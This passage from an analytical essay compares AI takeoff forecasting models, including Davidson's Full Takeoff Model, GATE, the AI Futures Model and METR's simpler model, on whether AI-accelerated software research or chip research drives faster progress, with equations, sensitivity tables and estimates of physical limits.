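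The two assumptions at the top of the list concern how far AI has to go, and the way the model's code uses them has drawn criticism. The code extrapolates the requirements for easier tasks from the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. Suppose new evidence shows that full automation needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32. The gap widens from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude, and the code stretches the rest of the scale in proportion, which lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. As a result, evidence that the hardest tasks are harder makes investors in the model respond about 2.5 years sooner.

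This side effect, an arbitrary change in the date when investors respond, distorts the hardware forecast much more than the software forecast. The response raises growth in hardware research input from 4% to 17%, but growth in software research input only from 20% to 25%.

Critics also object to changing one assumption while holding the others fixed. A shortage of training data, for instance, could both slow automation and discourage investment. The simulations correlate some assumptions, such as investment in different areas, but the model has no input for data. Davidson lists this omission among the model's limitations, along with the assumption that people move immediately to new work when AI takes over their tasks. After allowing for such problems, he expected the transition to take about 30% longer in general, but also saw a somewhat higher chance that it would take less than a year.

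### GATE lets spending drive research

Epoch AI built GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) around a feedback loop in which investment pays for more computation, computation produces more capable AI, and AI raises economic output, which pays for further investment. GATE models software and chip research with two versions of the research equation, using spending in place of research input E. Neither equation includes AI labour, so AI can speed up research only by making the economy richer, which makes more money available for research. The AI Futures Project groups GATE with the Full Takeoff Model as a simulation of automated AI research, but neither the software loop nor the hardware loop operates directly in GATE.

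Epoch AI chose this approach partly for simplicity. It also argues that spending becomes a better measure of research input as research depends less on human labour. But automation should let each dollar buy more research, because AI labour can be much cheaper than human labour. GATE leaves out that gain for both software and hardware research because the constants in its equations stay fixed.

The default settings nevertheless give software several early advantages. Software efficiency starts out growing by 70% a year and hardware by 27.5%. Doubling research spending in either field raises its growth rate by about 10%, which adds 7 percentage points in software and 3 in hardware. (A table in GATE's documentation lists a smaller λ for software, which would reduce the 7 points to 3.)

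Doubling software research spending is also far cheaper. Epoch AI puts initial spending at about $5 billion a year for software and $100 billion for hardware, so an extra dollar produces about fifty times as much growth when spent on software research. That ratio is too high, because the software figure covers researchers' pay but not computing power for experiments, which usually costs more, and the hardware figure includes companies such as Intel that do much of their research for other markets. With corrected figures, software research would probably still produce more growth per dollar.

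Hardware does comparatively better over the longer run. Epoch AI starts from returns to additional researchers of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. It then assumes that the effective number of researchers grows only about a third as fast as spending, so each doubling of spending eventually produces 1.8 doublings of FLOP per dollar and 0.4 doublings of software efficiency.

In GATE, as in reality, hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips. Old chips leave the stock at a rate of 30% a year, so if a company kept its total computing power constant, new chips would provide half of it after about 2.3 years. The company could add better chips faster, but adjustment costs would make them increasingly expensive.

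These costs represent bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. They depend on how much computing power buyers add in a year relative to the existing stock. GATE's default settings give these multiples of the ordinary price:

| Computing power added per year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost of the new computing power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times the ordinary price |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
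| 100% | 10 times |
| 150% | 21 times |

Recent experience suggests that the defaults are too severe. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the last row of the table after allowing for retired chips. Buyers pay about four times what it costs Nvidia to make its products, but far less than 21 times the ordinary price, and performance per dollar has kept improving.

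The formula measures expansion in computing power, so adjustment costs rise with better chips as well as with more chips. Suppose this year's purchases are set to double the stock's computing power when a design with 40% more FLOP per dollar arrives. The same budget would then buy only about 13% more new computing power, because higher adjustment costs would offset most of the improvement. In reality, a design that does more calculation with the same memory and factory space can relieve a bottleneck, so GATE understates what hardware research could contribute during a boom.

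GATE may also favour hardware because it has a single planner who invests for the benefit of the whole economy. In reality, chip designers, manufacturers and AI laboratories are separate companies, which would probably invest less in research whose benefits go mostly to others. Users can include some of this underinvestment through an optional setting.

Investment drives most of the early acceleration. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that spending on computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. GATE can represent progress in both software and hardware research, but it doesn't estimate how much AI would speed up either one by doing the research itself.

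### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project modelled software research in much more detail. In the December 2025 version, AI first automates coding, then research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. Between these two milestones, AI can write all of a laboratory's code but people still direct the research, so this stage is also partial automation. In the final stage, people are no longer needed and AI improves itself.

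The AI Futures Project projects computing power and the number of human researchers year by year and feeds them into its model as outside inputs. It says it does not model the automation of hardware research or chip production. In most of its simulations, more than half of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software, but this is not evidence that software research responds more strongly to AI than chip research does.

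Computing power still has a large influence on the forecast. An earlier version put full automation of coding up to five years sooner. About one year of the difference comes from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and about another year comes from recognising that software research needs computing power for experiments.

After AI has taken over all the research, the software loop often can't sustain acceleration without more chips. With the model's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of progress. The doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. In some of the others, AI needs further growth in computing power to reach superintelligence, meaning it far exceeds the best people at nearly every thinking task.

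The group leaves out hardware because it has longer lead times. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the results partly to account for this. He raises the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year from the simulated 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. His adjustment also covers automation of chip production and the wider economy, and a possible shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Even so, the pattern fits a hardware loop that adds little in the first year and much more by the third.

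In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. If AI does automate coding by mid-2028, very few chips designed with today's AI will be in use by then.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa reduced them to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. The core equation is short enough to show where progress comes from:

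dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks AI can do, and C is computing power. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how strongly progress responds to labour and computing power. In a second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C × S) increases, approaching 100% but never reaching it.

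L/(1−f) is the number of people per remaining task. Extra AI effort on the automated tasks has no benefit, so the boost equals the minimum in Davidson's automation formula. With half the tasks automated, the boost is 2 times, compared with a maximum of 8 times under Davidson's best guess. The AI Futures Model falls between the two, because its value of ρ = −2 for coding tasks would allow a boost of at most 2.8 times.

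Both L and C are set outside the model. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its growth slows gradually from 2-fold to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. AI never changes this path, however good it becomes at designing chips.

The equation can be used to test whether that omission matters. In the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ is about 0.69. With these values, automating half of the tasks makes software progress 16% faster, while one year of growth in computing power makes it 93% faster. METR also finds that growth in computing power has a larger effect on research output than growth in labour, even though AI is adding much of the labour.

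If FLOP per dollar continues to rise by 49% a year, better chips account for about two-fifths of a 2.6-fold increase in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI made chip research progress 20% faster, the extra computing power after three years would speed up software research by about 18%, slightly more than the gain from automating half of the software tasks. This calculation leaves out the delay before better chips replace older ones, so the real gain would come later. It also leaves out the direct benefit of more computing power for training AI.

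METR's median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. The date depends most on how quickly software progress gets harder and on how much automation each gain in effective compute brings. Changing labour's share of research has little effect on the date, because labour and computing power both grow quickly. However, the forecast does not show that the software loop could have produced the same progress without a growing supply of chips.

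### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Most of Davidson and Houlden's analysis in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins after full automation. They imagine a laboratory that can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their median case, software progress immediately becomes 8 times as fast. They hold computing power constant from then on and simulate how far AI can improve its own software.

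They estimate about a 60% chance that the software loop would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit at least ten years of progress into one. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent rate, including gains from growing computing power.

The constant stock of chips has a large effect on their estimate of software's returns. They start with a study of image-recognition models and make a series of adjustments:

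| Adjustment | Returns to software research (r) |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency of image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Include post-training | 4 |
| Remove growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove gains that depend on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for research getting harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

Removing the two benefits of growing computing power reduces r from 4 to 1.7. The later adjustment brings it close to 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. This suggests that the software loop is much stronger when hardware is also improving. The steps involve a lot of judgement, and Davidson and Houlden use a final range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

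One version of the simulation covers partial automation. AI initially makes software progress 10% faster, and this boost grows steadily over five years to its full value, which is 8 times in the median case. AI becomes more useful to researchers in this version because computing power grows, doubling 12 times in five years, or about 5.3-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden set that rate in advance as an input to the simulation.

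The simulation also assumes throughout the five years that AI labour rises in step with software efficiency, as it would after full automation. Feedback should be weaker while people still do part of the research, so the early part of the simulation probably overstates the software loop. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one stays at about 60%, while the chance of fitting in ten years rises to about a third. Davidson and Houlden think the increase probably comes from other changes in this version, which assume higher returns to research and more room for software to improve before it reaches its limits.

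### Do the reasons for leaving out hardware hold up?

The three software models include some chip progress, but they leave out any acceleration of it caused by AI. METR's and the AI Futures Project's models, for example, both include continued growth in computing power, some of which comes from better chips. The omission matters little if AI barely speeds up chip research, or if the resulting chips arrive after full automation.

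Whether hardware improvements arrive in time depends on how long partial automation lasts. In Davidson's simulations, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from being able to do 20% of software and hardware research tasks to being able to do all of them. With AI's help, it might take a little over two years from the start of a new chip's design until the chips produced match the existing stock of computing power. A design started early would therefore be useful for roughly half of the period, although most new manufacturing processes would come too late. In the fastest tenth of simulations, the transition takes less than 1.6 years, which leaves almost no time for new chips.

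Long lead times are therefore a good reason to leave out hardware if software automation is quick. But the forecasts of quick automation come partly from models without a hardware loop, so they can't show whether hardware matters in a slower transition. For example, if AI takes five years or more to master research taste, better chips could help it do so.

Davidson and Houlden give a different reason for holding the stock of chips constant, which is that the assumption is conservative. That is true for a forecast of total progress, because more computing power would only add to it. The assumption also suits their purpose, which is to find out what software could achieve alone. But a simulation that leaves out the hardware loop can't show which loop is stronger. Davidson has built models both with and without hardware research, so the choice seems to reflect the question he was asking rather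 than a fixed view that hardware is unimportant.

Of these five models, only the Full Takeoff Model has AI doing both software and hardware research, and under its original assumptions the two loops are almost equally strong. With current growth rates, the software loop would probably be stronger early on, but mainly because software is already improving faster. The models provide little evidence that AI accelerates software research by a larger percentage than hardware research.

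| Model | Research AI automates | Hardware lag | Main source of early acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Software and hardware | A delay before new chips, then gradual growth of the stock | Larger budgets, followed by both loops at similar rates |
| *GATE* (2025) | Neither directly, since spending drives both | Better hardware reaches only new purchases, and rapid expansion raises costs | Investment, which grows with the economy |
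| AI Futures Model (2025) | Software only | None, because computing power follows an outside forecast | Automated coding, with growing computing power for experiments |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Software only | None, because computing power follows an outside forecast | Growing computing power, with a smaller contribution from automated labour |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Software only | None, because computing power is constant or follows a preset path | In the version with partial automation, a boost tied to growing computing power |

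## Why does one growth model rank hardware research first?

The growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also lets AI improve software and chips at once. Automating a given share of chip research counts five times as much in this model as automating the same share of software research. Davidson and colleagues take the automated shares as given and work out whether growth then accelerates by itself. They don't forecast when AI will be able to do each task.

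In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that economists previously studied this question with a single equation for a machine that improves itself. One number in that equation determines whether growth fades or explodes. The newer model replaces the single machine with a network of research fields, where progress in one field makes research in the others more productive.

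### Two technologies that help each other

We first consider only software and chips, and assume that investment in chips is fixed. Total AI labour then depends on software efficiency multiplied by FLOP per dollar. AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research and a share f_H of the tasks in hardware research, and people do the rest.

In the basic version of the model, 1% more AI labour raises software research input by f_S per cent. For example, if AI does half the tasks, research input rises by 0.5%. Multiplying this rise by the returns to software research, r_S, gives the eventual improvement in software, r_S · f_S per cent. The same increase in AI labour eventually improves chips by r_H · f_H per cent.

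Both improvements add to AI labour, which does the next round of research in both fields. If together they come to more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the last. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if

r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H > 1

The two terms are added together because software and hardware research share one pool of AI labour. Suppose AI does 50% of software research and 15% of hardware research, with r equal to 1 for software and 5 for hardware. Multiplying each share by its r gives terms of 0.5 and 0.75. If better software helped only software research, and better hardware only hardware research, neither loop would sustain itself. An initial 1% gain would lead to further gains of 0.5% and then 0.25% in software, and of 0.75% and then 0.56% in hardware. With a shared pool, 1% more AI labour leads to another 1.25% and then another 1.56%, so the two loops together sustain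 themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and generalise the calculation. They multiply the responses along each route by which a technology affects its own progress, then add the products.

### Output that pays for more chips

The next step is to let investment in chips grow with the economy. AI can raise economic output by doing some of the work of producing goods and services and some of the general research that makes other industries more productive. Let f_Y be the automated share of production and f_A the automated share of general research.

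Suppose workers earn 60% of national income and the owners of buildings and machines earn the rest. Then 1% more AI labour directly raises output by 0.6 · f_Y per cent. The economy invests part of the extra output in more buildings and machines, which raises output further, until the total gain reaches f_Y per cent. The effect of an improvement in general technology grows in the same way, to r_A · f_A divided by 0.6.

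If the economy spends a constant share of its income on chips, 1% more output also buys 1% more chips. Adding this economic loop to the two technological ones gives the full condition:

r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H + (r_A / labour's share of income) · f_A + f_Y > 1

Davidson and colleagues take their values of r from historical studies of chips, AI software and the wider economy, which gives

1 · f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A + f_Y > 1

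With a labour share of 60%, the 0.53 corresponds to an r of about 0.32 for general research. New ideas have become harder to find at a much faster rate in general research than in chip technology, so automating general research does the least for self-sustaining growth.

In everyday terms, the condition holds if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, including the value of better algorithms and chips.

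### Which combinations cross the threshold

The condition makes it easy to compare different patterns of automation:

| What AI automates | Share needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research equally | 17% |
| All four kinds of work equally | 13% |
| General research only | Impossible, since full automation gives only 0.53 |

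Hardware comes first because its returns to research are five times as high. The model doesn't assume that chip research is easier to automate or that AI will reach it sooner.

In the column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, but the condition gives a ratio of five. The ratio between hardware and general research is 9.4, so they may have meant that comparison.

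A field's contribution depends on both its weight and how much of it AI has automated. If Anthropic's August figure of 26% were a fair measure of f_S, software research would contribute 0.26. Hardware research would contribute as much once AI did just over 5% of it. The two fields can therefore add equally to the long-run strength of the feedback even when AI does a much larger share of software research.

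The feedback matters even below the threshold. If the sum is 0.75, an outside improvement of 1% leads to another 0.75%, then 0.56% and so on, for a total of 4%. As the sum approaches 1, the total grows without limit. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of all tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. In a simplified version of their equations, growth becomes 1.4 times as fast with 4% of tasks automated, 2.3 times with 8% and 9 times with 12%.

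### How much depends on the returns

Half of software research and a tenth of hardware research lie exactly on the threshold, because each contributes 0.5. Small changes in the values of r move that case to either side:

| Returns to research | Software's contribution | Hardware's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software 1, hardware 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Software 1, hardware 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
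| Software 1.5, hardware 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Software 1.5, hardware 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

All these values are plausible, since estimates for software range from below 1 to above 2, and recent data on AI chips could imply a value as low as 2 for hardware. The same amount of automation could therefore leave the economy well short of self-sustaining acceleration or push it well past that point.

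Hardware's higher rank is more secure. In the last row of the table, each percentage point of automation is still worth more in hardware than in software, though only 1.7 times as much. The ranking would reverse only if software had the higher r, and few published estimates are consistent with that.

The exact weights are also doubtful because the r of 5 for hardware includes the contribution of equipment. With the estimates for thinking alone (about 3 for hardware and 0.3 to 0.7 for software), hardware research by itself would need 33% automation instead of 20%, and software research could not reach the threshold by itself. Automating half of software research and a tenth of hardware research would give a total of 0.45 to 0.65, below the threshold of 1. These estimates are too pessimistic for a growing economy, which can also buy more equipment and experiments. They make an explosion harder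 to reach but increase hardware's relative advantage.

### How long an explosion would take

Davidson and colleagues also simulate what happens after AI takes over fixed shares of each kind of work. The sums in this table come from putting those shares into the condition:

| What AI automates | Sum | Time to a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 years |
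| 80% of software research, 5% of everything else | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | About 9 years |

A singularity here is the date at which the equations give infinite output. Ord suggests treating it as a sign that something outside the model must start to determine output before then.

Even infinite growth in the model would not necessarily mean unlimited intelligence. Davidson and colleagues describe AI by how efficiently it runs, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. The model could understate progress, because AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent. But AI with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work whose quality no program can score.

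Hardware research plays a large part in the first two rows, even though both look like a software explosion. Automating 5% of it adds 0.25 to the sum in each row. Without that automation, the sum would fall from 1.33 to 1.08 in the first row and from 1.13 to 0.88 in the second, where growth would no longer explode.

The size of the sum determines whether growth can explode, but the first and last rows show that a larger sum doesn't always lead to a singularity sooner. Automating 20% of everything gives a higher sum than automating all of software research and 5% of the rest, but takes three years longer to reach a singularity. This is probably because software starts out growing three times as fast as chips in the model, so when AI does all the software research, most of the feedback runs through the faster technology.

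### Why the ranking doesn't settle which loop is faster early

The weights of 1 and 5 are long-run returns, and chip research takes a long time to deliver its full return. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the tasks in both fields and does just enough to keep pace with people. Research input rises by 11% in each, on top of its usual growth. If λ is 0.5 in both fields, and leaving out any further feedback, the research equation gives these gains over what would have happened without AI:

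| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after 1 year | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Gain in the long run | 11% | 69% |

Hardware eventually gains over six times as much as software, but software gains more than twice as much in the first year. On a logarithmic scale, software gets halfway to its final gain in little more than a year, while hardware takes about 18 years. The same equations could therefore favor software for someone who cares about the next two years and hardware for someone who cares about the next fifty.

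The simulations also have AI take over its whole share of each kind of work on the first day, after which the shares stay the same. In reality, the shares rise gradually and at different speeds. If AI takes over half of software research several years before it reaches a tenth of hardware research, only the software loop operates during those years. The condition depends only on the combination of shares that AI eventually reaches, so the order of automation doesn't affect it.

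The equations also leave out the time it takes to design and manufacture chips. In the model, an improvement in FLOP per dollar adds to AI labour immediately, but a real chip design takes more than two years to reach most users. A six-year explosion would leave time for only about two design cycles at today's speed, and perhaps one new manufacturing process.

Adding a delay would change the dates in the simulations and slow the hardware loop more than the software loop, but it would not change whether the feedback can sustain itself. A fixed delay would also rule out a true singularity, though Ord shows that growth could still be faster than any exponential.

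The economic loop is also slow, because extra output has to accumulate before it can pay for many more chips. The stock of AI chips is now growing faster than economic growth can explain, because investors have been spending a rising share of income on chips. The condition describes what happens once that share stops rising, so it leaves out the main source of extra computing power during the current boom.

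At least one simplification understates the value of hardware research. Faster chips would shorten the sequential steps in a training run, which Trammell identifies as a limit on parallel research. A model that counts only total AI labour leaves out this benefit because it treats one double-speed chip as equal to two ordinary chips.

### Growth close to the threshold

Davidson and colleagues say their result shows what is possible. They note that even when the sum exceeds 1, a singularity may take many decades if the margin is small. In that time, physical limits or falling returns to research could bring the sum back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about their own models, in which feedback can accelerate progress for a while and then weaken. They still consider even a temporary acceleration important.

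It would be hard to tell from measurements which side of the threshold the economy was on. Ord warns that slight differences in feedback strength near the threshold lead to very different outcomes, and that measurements of AI progress are rough. Past returns also can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because a feedback loop may strengthen or weaken later.

If Trammell is right about the limits on parallel research, even a sum above 1 may raise the growth rate without causing lasting acceleration.

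### What bottlenecks do to the condition

The 13% threshold seems low, mainly because of how the basic model combines tasks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which research input is AI labour raised to the power f (the share of tasks automated), multiplied by human labour raised to the power 1 − f. A given percentage increase in AI labour therefore raises research input by the same percentage, however much AI labour there already is. With 20% of tasks automated, a million times as much AI labour multiplies research input by 16, which has no upper limit in this model.

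By contrast, the limit in this case is just under a doubling with Davidson's earlier best guess of ρ = −0.5. Adding more AI labour helps less and less as it becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening, because the growth that AI produces weakens AI's own effect.

The f in the condition is an effective share that measures how much research input rises when AI labour rises by 1%. With bottlenecks, f falls below the share of tasks that AI does. The second column below shows how far it falls if AI always does half the tasks and ρ is −0.5. The third shows the share of tasks AI would have to do to keep f at 20%, the threshold for hardware research alone.

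| AI effort per task, relative to human effort | Effective share if AI does half the tasks | Tasks AI must do for an effective share of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 20% |
| 10 times | 24% | 44% |
| 100 times | 9% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 3% | 89% |

If AI does half of hardware research, its contribution starts at 2.5, far above the threshold. It falls to 1.2 when AI effort per task is 10 times human effort, and to 0.45 at 100 times. An explosion driven by hardware research alone would therefore start and then fade, unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

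Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if the share of tasks left to people falls fast enough. The third column shows roughly how fast. Once AI does most of the tasks, the share left to people must fall roughly threefold with each tenfold increase in AI effort per task, for example from 29% to 11%. AI must therefore keep taking over tasks throughout the explosion, including ones that were too difficult for it at the start.

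Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), are less optimistic about the pace. They also let automation spread through the production of both goods and ideas, but they calibrate their model to the history of automation and assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Growth accelerates very slowly because, even after rapidly improving machines take over most tasks, the slowly improving human workers who do the rest hold back output.

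The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues show how fast automation would have to be to overcome bottlenecks, while Jones and Tonetti describe what happens if automation proceeds more as it has in the past. AI may automate research faster than earlier machines automated other work. Chan and colleagues cite the bottleneck result as indirect evidence that an explosion is possible, but they point out that there are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

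That gap affects the ranking of the two fields because hardware's fivefold weight depends on the assumption that tasks in chip research are as likely to become bottlenecks as tasks in software research. But chip research includes more physical work. If people still do that work while AI effort on the other tasks grows a hundredfold, half-automated chip research contributes 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 from half-automated software research without such a bottleneck.

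## When could the hardware loop overtake the software loop?

Chip research keeps producing gains for longer than software research, but chips start out improving more slowly. If AI raises research input by the same factor in both fields, software should gain more at first and hardware more later. The research equation gives a date when hardware overtakes software, but it shifts by several years under different assumptions.

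### A year-by-year illustration

Suppose a technology has been improving at a steady rate g because research input has been rising steadily too. AI then multiplies research input by m, once, and the usual growth continues on top. Let x be the extra efficiency that results, measured as the natural log of efficiency with AI's help divided by efficiency without it. The technology now grows at a rate of g · m^λ · e^(−βx), where the last factor is the drag from ideas that researchers have already used up. Subtracting the usual growth leaves

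dx/dt = g · (m^λ · e^(−βx) − 1)

Starting from x = 0, the solution is

x(t) = (1/β) · ln[m^λ − (m^λ − 1) · e^(−βgt)]

At first, x rises at a rate of g · (m^λ − 1), so the early gain depends on how fast the technology was already improving. After many years, the exponential term approaches zero and x levels off at r · ln(m), so the final gain depends on the returns to research.

In the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, software grows at 110% a year with an r of 1, and hardware grows at 37% with an r of 5. Setting λ to 1 in both fields makes β equal to 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. This example uses an m of 1.25, the value if 20% of tasks are automated and AI only keeps pace with people.

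| Time since the boost | Software gain x (as a percentage) | Hardware gain x (as a percentage) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.154 (17%) | 0.088 (9%) |
| 2 years | 0.201 (22%) | 0.169 (18%) |
| 3 years | 0.216 (24%) | 0.243 (27%) |
| 5 years | 0.222 (25%) | 0.372 (45%) |
| 10 years | 0.223 (25%) | 0.614 (85%) |
| Long run | 0.223 (25%) | 1.116 (205%) |

Hardware's total gain overtakes software's after about two and a half years. By then software has almost stopped improving, because with an r of 1, 25% more research eventually raises efficiency by only 25%. Hardware eventually triples, though it takes almost nine years to get halfway there on a log scale. Hardware's annual gain exceeds software's after only eleven months.

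These dates assume that AI researchers can use a better chip on the day someone invents it. Nvidia's Rubin chips took more than two years to go from announcement to large-scale sales. With a two-year lag for hardware, the hardware loop would overtake the software loop after about 4.7 years.

### What moves the crossing point

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When r changes, λ stays at 1 and β adjusts.

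| Assumption | Crossing with no lag | Crossing with a two-year hardware lag |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| Hardware r of 2 instead of 5 | 3.3 years | 5.4 years |
| Software r of 2 instead of 1 | 6.0 years | 8.2 years |
| Software r of 0.5 instead of 1 | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| λ of 0.5 in both fields, same r | 5.4 years | 7.6 years |
| Only thinking rises by 25%, with equipment and computing power fixed | 1.0 year | 3.5 years |
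| Boost grows gradually, reaching 1.25 after 5 years | 4.6 years | 8.9 years |

The returns to hardware research have little effect on when hardware overtakes software, even though they put hardware first in the long-run ranking. Cutting them from 5 to 2 delays the crossing by less than a year. The returns to software research matter much more because they determine the total that hardware has to pass.

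The row on thinking uses earlier estimates that people account for about a third of research spending in software and 60% in hardware. With these shares, AI labour raises total research input less in software than in hardware, so hardware catches up sooner.

The last row is probably the most realistic, since AI takes over tasks over several years. In that case most of the extra research is always recent. Software has already turned most of it into better algorithms, while chip research has barely begun to pay. (With the lag, the crossing comes after year 5, so the calculation lets the boost keep growing at the same pace.)

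All these cases give both fields the same boost, which favours hardware if AI is further ahead in software. Suppose AI automates half of software research and a tenth of hardware research, so that m is 2 for software and 1.11 for hardware. Software's gain then approaches 0.69 and hardware's only 0.53, so hardware never catches up. With half of software research automated, the crossing depends on the share in hardware as follows:

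| Share of hardware research automated | Crossing with no lag | Crossing with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never |
| 20% | 12 years | 14 years |
| 30% | 6 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 years |

The hardware loop overtakes the software loop only if the share is at least 13%. If the share is just above that, overtaking would take decades, which is too late to matter much in practice.

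The illustration leaves out the feedback from better AI to further research. With 20% of tasks automated in both software and hardware research, the combined feedback is already above the growth model's long-run threshold, so the gains would not level off as the first table suggests. Including this feedback makes little difference in the early years. In the growth model's basic form, it raises the two-year gains to about 30% for software and 24% for hardware, and moves the point where hardware overtakes software from 2.6 years to 2.7.

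The time it takes to replace old chips is missing too, so even the right-hand columns are somewhat generous to hardware.

### How much room each technology has left

A loop could also lose its lead by running out of possible improvements. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that effective compute could rise by about 12 orders of magnitude through software, 6 through chip technology and 5 through chip production on Earth. They equate three orders of magnitude with roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so software has room for about four such jumps and chip technology for about two. The calculations are in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note.

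The software estimate starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. In March 2025, the note assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, based on the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If a computation in GPT-6 is about as useful as one in a brain, AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, so it has at least that much room to improve.

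Software could also become more efficient than the human brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they could learn from much better material, and the brain evolved through blind search within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these further gains could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

For chips, the note measures operations per joule of energy. Current chips manage about 10^13. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If one low-precision operation erases about ten bits, a chip at this limit would do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's chips. The true ceiling could be higher, because the limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, a so far largely theoretical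 way of calculating without erasing information. But within the current chip paradigm, the note forecasts only a 200-fold improvement, or a little over 2 orders of magnitude.

Energy supply limits how far chip production can grow. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

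The chip figure is the best grounded of the three because it rests on known physics and one rough assumption about bits per operation. However, it is a limit on operations per joule, while the hardware loop in this comparison works by increasing operations per dollar. The two measures have recently improved at about the same rate, but they may not continue to.

The estimate of the software limit depends on comparing a computer's operations with a brain's and on guessing how far the brain is from perfect. In a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, one of them conceded that this limit is far more uncertain than the range they modelled, and thought that even a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

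The comparison is also uneven, because chips get both an ultimate ceiling and a lower one for the current paradigm, while software gets only an ultimate ceiling. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, just as the best silicon chip may fall far short of physical limits. A lack of training data could stop software progress even earlier, particularly in skills that people rarely put into words. Software's lead of 12 to 6 therefore compares what any future algorithm might do with what any future (irreversible) chip might do, and is much weaker evidence of which technology will slow down first.

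### Why distant ceilings matter little at first

In the illustration, AI's help eventually makes software 25% more efficient, which is about a tenth of an order of magnitude. That gain is negligible whether the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away or only 3. Ordinary progress moves software and chips toward their limits faster. At the growth model's rates, it would improve software by 2.4 orders of magnitude and chips by 0.8 in five years.

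At least in the simplest model, a ceiling also has little effect until a technology gets close to it. Ord describes the slowdown with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is the technology's current level and K is the ceiling. A technology at a thousandth of its ceiling grows 0.1% more slowly than it would without one, and a technology at a tenth of its ceiling grows 10% more slowly. Real technologies may slow down sooner because the easy improvements run out first.

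Only the ceiling for current chips could matter within a decade or so. At 49% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 13 years, and five years of progress would use up more than a third of it on a log scale. If r fell gradually along the way, hardware would lose some of the long-run advantage that lets it overtake software. A new kind of chip would remove the limit, but it would probably need new manufacturing processes and equipment, which have the longest lags.

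Software progress can also hit a low ceiling when AI improves only some parts of model development, because the other parts soon limit the gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The software loop could then lose its lead years before any physical limit is near.

### Three ways the order could play out

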